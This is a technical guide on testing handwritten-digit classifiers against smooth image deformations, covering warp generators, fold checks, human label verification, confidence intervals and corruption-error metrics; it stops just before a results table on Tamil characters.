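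The main advantage of this generator is that it can produce both global and local deformations. If the random shifts match a rotation or a slant, the spline rotates or slants the entire image exactly, and in other draws it bends the image locally. Ruderman and colleagues acknowledge that the class is artificial but regard it as a reasonable first approximation to natural deformations. The drawback for digits is that the border moves too, so a strong field can push ink out of the frame.

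### Sinusoidal bends

Some recent work uses a single wave per axis. Beckmann, Beinert and Bresch (2025), in *Normalized Radon Cumulative Distribution Transforms for Invariance and Robustness*, give pixel (j, k) of an image N pixels wide the grey value found at

(j + a₁ sin(2πf₁k/N), k + a₂ cos(2πf₂j/N)).

The amplitudes a₁ and a₂ are in pixels, and the frequencies f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of waves across the image. A pixel's horizontal shift depends only on its row, and its vertical shift only on its column.

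When both amplitudes equal a and both frequencies equal the same whole number f, the root-mean-square displacement is a, the gradient is 2πfa/N, and the equivalent smoothing width σ is N/(2πf). A single wave of amplitude 1 across a 28-pixel digit has a gradient of 0.22 and an equivalent σ of 4.5 pixels, nearly the same as the sine series with c = 3.

A wave along one axis can never fold the image by itself, because it only slides rows or columns past each other. The two waves together cannot fold it as long as

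a₁a₂f₁f₂ (2π/N)² < 1.

All the settings in their main test on bent symbols meet this condition. The setting closest to the limit uses amplitudes of up to 7.5 pixels and frequencies of up to 4 on images 256 pixels wide, and the left side of the condition reaches only about 0.54.

The method's weakness is that its fields vary too little. Four random numbers determine the whole field, and the formula has no random phase or sign. With positive amplitudes, the rows or columns near one edge always start to bend in the same direction, so the average over many fields is not zero. A classifier could do well on this test and still fail on digits bent the opposite way. Adding a random phase to each wave removes the bias.

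The image size also matters when copying the settings. *Generalizations of the Normalized Radon Cumulative Distribution Transform for Limited Data Recognition* (Beckmann, Beinert and Bresch, 2025) uses the same formula with amplitudes from 0.5 to 2 pixels, again on images 256 pixels wide. Scaled down to images 28 pixels wide, these become 0.05 to 0.22 pixels, too little to test a digit classifier. In both papers, the bent images are synthetic symbols and the MNIST digits are only rotated, scaled and shifted, so the accuracies on those digits don't measure tolerance to bending.

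### The shortcut in Infinite MNIST

The generators so far read each new pixel from a displaced position in the old image. Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, needed millions of warped digits for training and used a cheaper approximation. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write it as

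x(u − ατ(u)) ≈ x(u) − ατ(u) · ∇x(u),

where ∇x(u) is the slope of the grey values at point u, horizontally and vertically. Instead of moving ink, the program predicts from the slope how much each pixel would brighten or darken if the ink moved. It can store the slopes of every digit and a supply of random fields in advance. A new image then takes a few multiplications and additions per pixel, with no interpolation. Infinite MNIST also adds small translations in one of eight directions.

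The prediction is good for shifts well below a pixel and fails for larger ones. The table shows a row of pixels across a soft-edged stroke, with paper at 0 and full ink at 1, and the slope at each pixel, estimated from its two neighbours.

| Row of pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stroke | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| True shift by 1 pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
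| Approximation, 1 pixel | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| True shift by 2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approximation, 2 pixels | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a displacement of one pixel, the stroke widens and a patch beside it becomes lighter than blank paper. At two pixels, some ink exceeds the maximum value, and pixel 7, which the stroke should reach, is still blank. Clipping removes the impossible values but leaves the stroke in the wrong place. A classifier that fails on such images may be reacting to these artefacts rather than to the change of shape. Bietti and Mairal varied α from 0.01 to 3, but these values are not displacements in pixels, because α multiplies a field that has its own magnitude.

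This method first produced MNIST8M, a collection of 8.1 million digits. Its files were lost from their server in 2014, and the developers published the generating code, *InfiMNIST*, in their place. Every image has a whole-number index that fixes both the source digit and the changes applied to it, so two laboratories can produce identical images by using the same range of indices. However, Loosli and colleagues warped the MNIST training digits. A classifier trained on MNIST has already been fitted to the originals, so a fair robustness test has to apply the deformations to test digits.

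### Velocity fields

A displacement field tells each point where to go in a single jump, and two points can jump past each other. Medical image registration, which aligns scans of different patients, often requires maps without such folds. Bostelmann, Gildemeister and Lellmann (2024), in *Stationary Velocity Fields on Matrix Groups for Deformable Image Registration*, point out that folds are hard to rule out when a program builds the displacement directly as a sum of splines or similar functions. The usual remedy is a stationary velocity field v, which works like a steady current. Each point x drifts with the current for one unit of time, and the deformation φ takes it to where it ends up:

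∂φ(x, t)/∂t = v(φ(x, t)), with φ(x, 0) = x.

If v is smooth, two points that start apart never meet, because following the flow backward from a meeting point would take both to the same starting point. Reversing the flow undoes the deformation, so the deformation is a diffeomorphism.

Suppose the field pulls every point towards the centre line of the image with a strength of 1.5 times its distance from the line. If the field is used as a displacement, a point 2 pixels to the right of the line lands 1 pixel to the left. Points on the left also cross over, swapping the two sides of the strip around the line. If the field is used as a velocity, the point slows as it approaches the line. After one unit of time it is still 2e^(−1.5), or about 0.45, pixels to the right, and the strip is less than a quarter of its original width.

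A method called scaling and squaring can follow the current with little computation. It divides v by a power of two, such as 64, and treats the result as a displacement, which is safe because the shifts are so small. Applying this deformation twice gives the drift for twice the time. Applying the new deformation twice doubles the time again, so six doublings cover all 64 steps. In the example, this puts the point at 0.44 pixels instead of 0.45.

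For a digit test, v can be any of the smooth random fields above. The sine series is convenient because its velocity is zero along the border, so the frame stays in place. The displacement no longer equals v, so the tester has to measure it afterwards. At moderate strength, the extra work makes little difference. With a displacement of one pixel and a gradient of 0.22, the drift and the direct jump typically differ by less than a tenth of a pixel.

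Bostelmann and colleagues report that velocity fields work poorly for large deformations, particularly large rotations. But the difficulty was in finding the one field that aligns two given brain scans. A robustness test only has to draw fields at random, so it doesn't require that search.

### Choosing a generator

| Generator | What the tester sets | Can it fold the image? | When to prefer it |
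|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred noise | Smoothing width σ, scaling factor α | Yes, if strong for its σ | Comparison with published results on elastic deformation |
| Sine series | Temperature T, cutoff c | Yes, if T is high for its c | Calculable strength and smoothness, with a fixed border |
| Control points and thin-plate spline | Number of points, largest shift C | Yes, if neighbouring points move very differently | A mixture of bends with rotation, slant and scaling |
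| Sinusoidal bends | Two amplitudes, two frequencies | Not while a₁a₂f₁f₂(2π/N)² is below 1 | A simple test that is easy to check by eye, with random phases added |
| Slope approximation (Infinite MNIST) | Multiplier α of a stored field | It moves no points, but strong settings create false ink | Very large numbers of weak, exactly repeatable warps |
| Stationary velocity field | Strength and smoothness of the velocity | No, apart from numerical error | Strong deformations that must remain reversible |

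## Choosing how strong the deformation may be

A deformation test on digits is useful only within a limited range of strengths. If the points move too little, resampling the image matters as much as changing the digit's shape. If they move too far, the image folds or the digit turns into another digit. On a 28-pixel image, the useful range is about half a pixel to two pixels for broad bends, and it almost disappears for bends as narrow as a stroke.

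### Interpolation and the lower limit

When bilinear interpolation shifts a stroke by a fraction f of a pixel, each new pixel mixes two old ones with weights 1 − f and f. The result is the intended shift plus a small blur with variance f(1 − f). The blur is zero for a shift of a whole pixel and greatest at half a pixel, where its standard deviation is half a pixel. The table averages this variance over normally distributed shifts because the random generators produce shifts of that kind.

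| Root-mean-square displacement (pixels) | Typical shift per axis | Typical blur per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

At a displacement of 0.1 pixels, the blur is three times as wide as the shift, so a classifier that loses accuracy may be reacting to softer strokes rather than to the shift. From half a pixel upwards, the shift keeps growing while the blur stays the same.

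Petrini and colleagues checked this by repeating their measurements with bilinear and with Gaussian interpolation. They tracked relative stability, the output change caused by smooth deformations divided by the change caused by random pixel noise of equal size. On CIFAR-10 photographs the two methods gave different values at small displacements and the same values once points moved about one pixel. On MNIST the choice made no difference at one pixel. They therefore used only settings with a displacement of at least half a pixel, which for the sine series means

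T > 1/(πn² ln c).

This uses their approximation for large cutoffs. The exact sum for c = 3 on a digit image gives a minimum T of about 0.0006. Half a pixel is a working limit for relative stability, and accuracy may be less sensitive than stability to the interpolation method.

Petrini and colleagues set the width of the Gaussian to 0.47 pixels, so that about four pixels contribute to a point midway between them, as in bilinear interpolation. Even when nothing moves, this blurs a stroke one pixel wide, lowering its ink from 1 to 0.83 and leaving 0.09 on either side. They therefore compared each warped image with an equally blurred, unwarped one.

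The same control works for accuracy. When displacements are half a pixel or more, bilinear interpolation adds an average blur with a variance of about 1/6 along each axis. A tester can reproduce this blur by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, using weights of 1/12, 10/12 and 1/12, first along the rows and then along the columns. If accuracy is 99.0% on these blurred but unwarped digits and 97.5% on the warped ones, the warp accounts for a loss of 1.5 points, regardless of accuracy on the untouched digits.

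### Testing a field for folds

Where a field folds, the new image shows the same piece of the old one three times, with the middle copy mirrored. The standard test uses the Jacobian determinant, which compares the area of a tiny patch before and after the map u + τ(u):

J = (1 + ∂τₓ/∂x)(1 + ∂τᵧ/∂y) − (∂τₓ/∂y)(∂τᵧ/∂x).

Where J is 0.5, the map halves the patch's area, and where J is negative, it turns the patch over. If the border stays fixed and J is positive everywhere, the field has no folds.

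On a pixel grid, the program has to estimate the four rates of change from differences between neighbouring shifts, and the usual estimate can miss a fold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration*, trace the problem to central differences, which compare the shifts of the pixels to the left and right, and of those above and below, but ignore the shift of the pixel in the middle. If only the middle pixel moves, by 1.5 pixels to the right, it jumps over its neighbour, but the central estimate of J there is still exactly 1, the same as for an unchanged image.

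To fix this, Liu and colleagues compute four determinants at every pixel, each combining the difference to the left or right neighbour with the difference to the upper or lower one. Each determinant describes a triangle formed by the pixel and two of its neighbours. In the example the four values are 2.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the misleading central estimate is their average, 1. The field is free of folds at the pixel level only if all four determinants are positive at every pixel. *A Bi-variant Variational Model for Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2023) makes a similar point about grid cells, where the determinant at the centre can be positive even though one of the cell's triangles has flipped.

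The check takes very little computation on 784 pixels, so a tester can run it on every field and redraw those that fail. But redrawing removes the most strongly bent fields, so the remaining ones are gentler than the nominal strength suggests. The tester should therefore report the share of rejected fields and measure the displacement on those that remain.

### How far points can move before the image folds

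Petrini and colleagues use a stricter condition that leads to a formula for the largest usable strength. A tiny step in direction e becomes e + (e·∇)τ after the map. They require every such step to turn by less than 90 degrees. This rules out folds, because anyone walking in a straight line from one point to another would then always be moving forward in the mapped image too, and could never return to the starting place. The condition at each point is

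Ξ = ½ (√(‖∇τ‖² − 2 det ∇τ) − tr ∇τ) < 1,

where ‖∇τ‖² adds up the squares of the four rates of change at that point and tr ∇τ is ∂τₓ/∂x + ∂τᵧ/∂y. Ξ is the strongest squeeze in any direction. If it is 0.4, points lying along that direction end up at 60% of their former distance, measured along it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A half-turn of the whole image fails it and folds nothing.

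They then drew many random fields and found that the median, over fields, of the largest Ξ in the image is close to (c/2)√(π³T ln c). Keeping this below 1 requires

T < 4/(π³c² ln c).

Inserting this bound into their formula for the displacement, d² ≈ (π/4)n²T ln c, cancels the logarithm and leaves

d < n/(πc).

The largest displacement is therefore proportional to the width of the image and inversely proportional to the cutoff. The table applies this relation to a 28-pixel digit. The third column uses the exact sum instead of the approximate displacement formula, because the difference matters on an image this small.

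| c | Limit n/(πc) | Limit with the exact sum | T between half a pixel and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 0.0006–0.013 |
| 5 | 1.8 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 0.0004–0.0032 |
| 15 | 0.6 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 0.00019–0.00021 |

These limits are based on a median, so about half of the fields violate the condition at the limit, and the limits are therefore not safe settings. The formula for Ξ was fitted to measurements and may be less accurate at c = 3, where only four waves make up each axis.

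For other generators, the root-mean-square gradient g is a more convenient guide. If the four rates of change at a point are independent and normal with equal variance, as they are for blurred noise, the probability that J is negative there is exactly

½ exp(−2/g²).

| Gradient g | Share of points in a fold | Pixels in a fold on a 28-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0002% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.1 |
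| 0.6 | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 17 |
| 1.0 | 6.8% | 53 |

Folding is negligible up to a gradient of about 0.4 and common above 0.6. Petrini and colleagues' limits correspond to gradients between 0.4 and 0.5, so the two approaches agree. For blurred noise, g = d/σ, so a smoothing width of 4 pixels allows displacements of about 1.6 to 2 pixels. Simard and colleagues' 2003 setting of 1.96 pixels without normalisation is at the upper end of this range, and a small share of its images will contain a fold.

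### Measurements on digits at one pixel with c = 15

Petrini and colleagues measured relative stability on MNIST at a displacement of one pixel with cutoffs of 3, 5 and 15. One pixel is well inside the limits in the table for c = 3 and c = 5, but almost twice the limit for c = 15. At c = 15 the gradient is 0.78, so about 2% of the image, or some 15 pixels per digit, lies in folds. These pixels form small patches, so nearly every field must fold somewhere.

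The result at c = 15 therefore does not measure stability to diffeomorphisms. Much of the folded area is blank background, where folding changes nothing, and on the ink folding mostly roughens the edges of strokes. A network may well classify such images correctly, but that would be little evidence of how it handles bent digits. The conclusions at c = 3 and c = 5 do not depend on the result at c = 15.

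Lowering the strength hardly helps, because with c = 15 the folding limit is about half a pixel, which is also where interpolation begins to have an effect. This leaves almost no usable strength on a 28-pixel image. For a displacement of one pixel, the exact sum allows cutoffs up to 7. A cutoff of 15 is harmless on larger images. With an image 320 pixels wide, like the photograph Petrini and colleagues use to illustrate their method, it allows displacements of up to 6.8 pixels.

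### When the digit becomes a different digit

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, observe that small deformations often preserve class labels, and give differently handwritten versions of one digit as an example. However, a deformation without folds can still change the label. A 1 and a 7 without a crossbar are both single strokes with two ends, so a smooth, reversible map can turn the 1 into a 7 by bending its top to the left.

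This takes little movement. If the 1 is 20 pixels tall and its top 6 pixels swing through 90 degrees, the tip moves 8.5 pixels, but the root-mean-square displacement over the stroke is only about 2.7 pixels. That is close to the folding limit for c = 3, where the points of the digit move farther than the average for the whole frame. A random field rarely has exactly this shape, but a smaller bend can also make the digit ambiguous. So can squeezing. At c = 3 and a displacement of one pixel, the strongest squeeze in a typical field shortens distances by about 44%. If it falls on the two-pixel gap that separates a 5 from a 6, the gap shrinks to 1.1 pixels, and interpolation fills part of what is left.

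Wong and colleagues, who define α as the displacement in pixels, reported that warped MNIST digits were occasionally hard to recognise once α reached 8, because an essential part of the digit had left the frame or the warp had put a "kink" in a stroke. Eight pixels is twice the width of the blank margin, which explains the lost parts. Their definition gives every shift the same length, which may explain some of the kinks.

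A displacement of 8 pixels is not a suitable general limit. Wong and colleagues used a smoothing width of 20 pixels, which mostly shifts the whole digit. With a width of 4, the same displacement gives a gradient of 2 and destroys the image. They also don't report how many digits they inspected or how many were illegible.

Better evidence on smoothness comes from printed characters. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) showed 44 people single letters and digits warped by smoothed random fields, on top of moderate shifts, rotations and changes of size. One kind of warp bent the whole character, and another made ripples about as wide as its strokes. People identified over 85% of the bent characters correctly at every level up to the strongest, 300, but they read rippled characters very well only up to level 40 and poorly from level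 60. The levels are proportional to the average movement of the ink, though the paper does not give them in pixels. If both scales use the same unit, ripples made characters hard to read at about a fifth of the movement at which bent characters were still mostly legible.

A convolutional network trained on 90,000 characters with the same distortions was still more than 99.5% accurate at level 60 of the ripples and more than 96% accurate at level 80. The images evidently still contained enough information to identify the characters, although people could no longer do so. A classifier can therefore be correct about an illegible digit even though people cannot confirm its answer. If the deformation has turned the digit into another one, however, the stored label is wrong. Chellapilla and colleagues also left out 0, 1, I, O and Q because they are easy to confuse, but a test on the ten digits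 has to include 0 and 1.

### Checking the labels with human readers

Asking people whether an image is readable does not show whether it has kept its label, because they may read it as a different digit. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people label images from five programs that alter or generate inputs until a classifier fails. For MNIST, they took 100 images from each program, all meant to be a 5. Two people labelled each image as one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit".

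Readers accepted the images from four of the five programs as digits at least 99% of the time. The share of accepted images that readers still labeled 5 ranged from 54% to 99%. It was lowest for two programs that use generative networks and highest for one that adds faint noise. For DeepJanus, which comes closest to a deformation because it moves the control points of the digit's outline, the share was 93%. The classifier was not clearly wrong about the other 7%. These programs search for images that the classifier gets wrong, so the rates do not apply to random deformations.

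*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is a good model for such a check. Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An altered image counted as having a new label if at least 70% of the people who labeled it chose the same wrong digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Because people rarely disagreed on unmodified digits, their disagreement on altered ones is evidence of the alteration's effect.

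A check for random deformations could run as follows.

1. Fix the smoothness and choose the strengths in advance, for example 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pixels.
2. At each strength, draw 100 test images of every digit and warp each with a new random field.
3. Mix them with an equal number of unwarped digits, blurred as in the control above. Show readers one image at a time, without the original, the label, the strength or the classifier's answer. No reader should see two versions of the same digit.
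4. Ask two questions, as *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) did with 349 participants: is this a digit, and if so, which one?
5. Collect five answers per image. Count the label as kept if at least four readers give the original digit, as changed if at least four agree on another digit, and as unclear otherwise.
6. Report the results for each digit separately, in a table of original digits against the digits people read.

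Step 6 matters because an average over all digits can hide label errors concentrated in one digit class. If the deformation turns a fifth of the 1s into 7s and leaves the other digits recognizable, only about 2% of all labels are wrong, but the measured accuracy on 1s is too unreliable to use.

The stop rule should be fixed before anyone sees the classifier's results. One reasonable rule is to end the test at the last strength where at most 4 of the 1,000 warped images, and at most 2 of the 100 for any one digit, have turned into a different digit or become unclear. The true rate is then below 1% overall and below about 6% for each digit, at 95% confidence for each limit taken separately. If the unwarped digits already exceed these counts, the readers or the display are at fault.

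The work is manageable. Chellapilla and colleagues' participants took an average of 19 seconds for ten characters. At that speed, having each of 2,000 images read by five people would take a little over five hours for each deformation strength, in total across all readers.

### What happens if 5% of the labels have changed

Suppose the tester skips this check, and people now read 500 of the 10,000 warped digits as different digits. Classifier A reads every image as people do. Classifier B is right on 97% of the other 9,500. On the 500 changed digits, it gives the old label 300 times, the new label 150 times and a third digit 50 times.

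| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged digits | 9,500 | 9,215 |
| Old label on changed digits | 0 | 300 |
| New label on changed digits | 500 | 150 |
| Accuracy against stored labels | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy against readers' labels | 100% | 93.7% |

Scored against the stored labels, B ranks slightly ahead of a perfect reader. When a deformation turns a 1 into a 7, the stored label is still 1, so A is marked wrong for answering 7 and B is marked right for answering 1. In general, a classifier with accuracy a on the unchanged digits can have a measured accuracy anywhere from 0.95a to 0.95a + 0.05, depending only on how it labels the changed ones. This range of five percentage points is larger than the difference between many digit classifiers.

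The human study from 2020 found a much larger gap on images that its experimenters had altered to change the digit, while limiting how much each pixel could change. A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to pixel changes of that size matched the original labels on 96% of 100 such images but agreed with human readers on only 63%. Moderate random warps will change the correct label of far fewer images, but the bias is in the same direction and grows with the strength of the deformation, so it is largest in the part of the test where classifiers differ most.

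## Running the test and reporting the loss of accuracy

Two laboratories can test the same kind of network on warped digits and report very different results if they train it on different images, draw different warps or summarise the errors differently. The procedure below fixes these choices before anyone sees a result.

1. Record every alteration of the training images, including small shifts and rotations.
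2. Choose at least two smoothing widths and, for each, several strengths within the limits derived above.
3. Draw several random fields per test image from fixed seeds, so that every classifier sees the same warped digits.
4. Measure accuracy on the original digits and on the blurred, unwarped control images.
5. Measure accuracy at every combination of strength and smoothing width, and plot the degradation curves.
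6. Tabulate the confusions between digits at each strength.
7. Compare classifiers image by image, and report the uncertainty.

### Training images and seeds

A network can learn to handle almost any single alteration by training on it. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their plain network separately on each of the 15 alterations in their main set, its accuracy on that alteration reached 98.6% to 99.4%. Training on other alterations can also help. The network's accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87% after training on 30 other alterations, including rotation, shear, scaling and an elastic transform. Reporting only that the training set contained no elastic deformation is therefore incomplete if the network trained on rotated or shifted digits.

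Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels. They discourage training on the tested corruptions and ask researchers to say whether they did so. They allow cropping during training, although it overlaps with translation.

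Fixed random seeds make the test repeatable. In *uTHCD-C*, a benchmark of altered Tamil characters, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) tie each seed to the image's index, so all their networks receive identical inputs. A tester can also generate one deformation field per draw and scale it to each strength from 0.5 to 2 pixels. If a digit is then classified correctly at 1 pixel but not at 1.5, the failure is due to the greater strength rather than a differently shaped deformation.

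For blurred noise on MNIST, a reasonable grid is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pixels of root-mean-square displacement at smoothing widths of 4 and 8 pixels. In the plain recipe, these displacements require α of about 9, 17, 26 and 35 at σ = 4, and twice as much at σ = 8. At equal displacement, any difference between the accuracy curves for the two widths comes from how tightly the strokes bend. A single run at zero strength is also a useful check, because it must reproduce the clean accuracy exactly.

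### Curves and confusion tables

The degradation curve has displacement in pixels on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one line per smoothing width. Averaging over strengths loses information that the curve keeps. Here are two invented classifiers:

| Displacement (pixels) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% | 98% | 96% | 87% | 95% |
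| Classifier B | 97% | 96% | 94% | 93% | 95% |

Classifiers A and B have equal averages, but A is the better choice for moderately distorted digits and B for strongly distorted ones. The average also depends on which distortion strengths the tester included. Without the 2-pixel column, A would lead by two points.

The confusion table has a row for each true digit and a column for each answer, so it shows which digits the network confuses. If accuracy on 9s falls from 99% to 85% and nearly all the errors are 4s, overall accuracy drops by about 1.4 points, but that figure alone would not identify the problem. The table is most useful when compared with the earlier one for human readers, because if people also read many of those 9s as 4s, the warp has made the digits ambiguous. Each digit has only about 1,000 test images, so the uncertainty in its accuracy is about three times as large as for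 the whole set.

### How certain an accuracy is

For independent images, the 95% interval around an accuracy p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 images, the confidence interval is ±0.43 percentage points at 95% accuracy and ±0.78 points at 80%, so it widens as accuracy falls.

Ten warps of each digit produce 100,000 answers, but these are not 100,000 independent observations, because a badly written 5 is likely to fail under many of its warps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the same problem for language models that answer each question several times. The variance of the measured accuracy is

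(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance in difficulty between images, W is the average variance between draws on the same image, and K is the number of draws per image. More draws reduce only the second term.

Suppose a classifier reads 90% of the digits correctly whatever the warp, and reads each of the other 10% correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, V is 0.0225 and W is 0.025.

| Draws per image | 95% interval | Interval if every answer counted as independent |
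|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.43 | ±0.43 |
| 5 | ±0.33 | ±0.19 |
| 10 | ±0.31 | ±0.14 |
| No limit | ±0.29 | 0 |

Five random deformations per image give most of the possible gain in precision here. To get the correct interval, the tester averages the results for each image, then computes the standard error from the 10,000 averages. These intervals apply to the classifier's accuracy on new digits. For a claim about only these 10,000 digits, the variance between images, V, is left out of the calculation, and ten deformations per image would narrow the interval to ±0.10 percentage points.

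Digits by the same writer are not fully independent either. Yadav and Bottou traced almost half of the MNIST test set, 4,999 images, to only 48 Census Bureau employees, or about 104 digits each. If the results for two digits by the same employee had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance for this half would double and its confidence interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. Yadav and Bottou consider the problem minor on clean digits because the employees' neat writing causes few errors. It may not be minor on warped digits, because a classifier can misread even neat writing once it is warped. Their reconstruction of MNIST lists the writer of every digit, so a tester can group the digits by writer when calculating the standard error. Miller found that such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

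None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Two copies of a network that start from different random weights can respond differently to warps, so supporting a claim about a type of network requires training and testing several copies.

### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose A gets 500 of 10,000 warped digits wrong and B gets 540 wrong. The separate intervals for their error rates, 4.6–5.4% and 5.0–5.8%, overlap, but the tester can do better by looking only at the digits on which exactly one of them fails. If B fails alone on n₁₂ digits and A fails alone on n₂₁, Yadav and Bottou's rule is that B is worse, with 95% confidence, when

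n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁).

If B alone misclassifies 170 digits and A alone misclassifies 130, the difference of 40 exceeds the required 29, and B is worse. If the counts are 420 and 380, the difference is still 40 but the required difference is 48, so the test is inconclusive. Pairing helps most when the classifiers tend to misclassify the same digits.

Paired comparison also holds up well when many researchers use one test set. Yadav and Bottou consider two classifiers that make 200 and 170 errors, of which 40 and 10 are not shared. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the first is worse, even if this is one of up to 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the corrected confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, too wide to distinguish it from the second.

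With several draws per image, the tester averages the difference between the two classifiers over each image's draws, then computes the standard error of these averages across images. Pairing is more effective here than in Miller's setting, where the random errors of two language models are unrelated, because fixed seeds give both classifiers the same warps, including the hard ones.

The bootstrap is an alternative. It resamples the test set with replacement thousands of times and counts how often each classifier is the most accurate. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) applied it to several leading MNIST methods and found no significant difference among three of them. For a deformation test, the program should draw each original image together with all its warped copies.

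Testing four strengths at two smoothing widths gives eight comparisons, and one of them can easily look significant by chance. The Holm correction limits this risk by requiring the smallest of the eight p-values to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) compares a new training method with a baseline on EMNIST letters under ten alterations. The new method did better in seven, worse in two and the same in one, but none of the ten differences was significant after Holm's correction, so the paper does not claim an improvement in robustness.

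Intervals can also show that a small loss is real. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests the effect of adding random noise to a network. Correlated noise gave the highest accuracy on eight of nine kinds of attacked or altered images, and raised accuracy on rotated images from 28% to 63%. On elastically deformed images, the same noise lowered accuracy from 79% to 77% (intervals 79–80% and 77–78%), a loss that an average over all nine kinds would have hidden.

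### Accuracy and changed answers

A classifier's answers can change without its accuracy changing, so Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish the probability that the answer on an altered image is correct from the probability that it matches the answer on the original. They call the rate of changed answers the flip probability.

If accuracy falls from 99% to 95% on 10,000 digits, between 4% and 6% of the answers must have changed. The minimum applies if the warp only turns correct answers into wrong ones, and the maximum if it also corrects all 100 original errors. The range is much wider for a weaker classifier, since one with 88% accuracy before and after the warp may have changed anywhere from 0% to 24% of its answers. A program that always answers "1" has a flip probability of zero and an accuracy of about 11%.

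Flips need no labels, so a tester can count them even at strengths where people no longer agree on the digit. Flips at those strengths are harder to interpret, because the changed answer may be right. The count also depends on which image is used for comparison. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each altered image with the original, but for gradual changes such as a slow tilt they compare it with the previous image in the sequence. If the original answer was 9 and the answers at four increasing strengths are 9, 4, 9 and 4, two differ from the original but three differ from the one before.

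### Corruption error and relative corruption error

To combine several alterations into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs. If E(c, s) is the error rate under alteration c at strength s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_ref(c, s).

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over all alterations. Both are usually given as percentages, with the reference network, AlexNet, at 100. ResNet-50, a later network, has a CE of 85 for elastic deformation, meaning that it makes 15% fewer errors than AlexNet on deformed photographs, compared with 45% fewer on unaltered ones.

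The relative corruption error compares losses instead of errors:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(c, s) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_ref(c, s) − E_ref,clean].

Other papers use these names for different formulas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) subtracts the clean error from the average altered error, without using a reference network. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which uses microscope images of tissue, divides the average altered error by the clean error. The table shows the results of all the formulas for two invented networks.

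| | Clean error | Average warped error | CE | Relative CE | Warped minus clean | Warped divided by clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 12% | 100 | 100 | 10 points | 6 |
| Network P | 1% | 9% | 75 | 80 | 8 points | 9 |
| Network Q | 12% | 15% | 125 | 30 | 3 points | 1.25 |

P misclassifies 9 in 100 warped digits and Q misclassifies 15, but Q has the better value in each of the last three columns. Even without warping, Q misclassifies many of the digits that a warp would make difficult, so it has less accuracy to lose.

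de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Field*, obtained such a reversal with real networks that diagnose diseases from photographs of mango leaves. Their reference, ResNet-101, had a clean error of 31.9%, against 0.6% for VGG-16. Under elastic deformation VGG-16 scored a CE of 45 but a relative CE of 148. Together these imply that ResNet-101's error rose from 32% to about 45% while VGG-16's rose from under 1% to about 20%. VGG-16 lost more and was still right far more often. Over all 19 alterations, ResNet-101 came fourth of five by mCE and first by relative mCE.

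The average can also depend heavily on one alteration that hardly affects the reference network. Mu and Gilmer report a relative mCE of 579 for a network trained to resist worst-case pixel noise. Brightening the digits lowered the accuracy of their reference network by only 1.9 points and that of the noise-trained network by 88. The resulting relative CE of more than 4,600 accounts for over half of the 579. A weak deformation poses the same risk, since the reference network may lose almost no accuracy. Publishing the clean and warped error rates avoids the problem, because readers can compute any of these scores from them.

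### Nine networks on Tamil characters

Preethi and colleagues altered 90,950 handwritten characters, from 156 classes and 753 writers, in ten ways at five levels. They took nine networks already trained to classify photographs and trained them on the characters, with random rotations of up to seven degrees, mirroring and colour changes but no elastic deformation. They trained and tested in five rounds, so that each image was tested once. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five levels.

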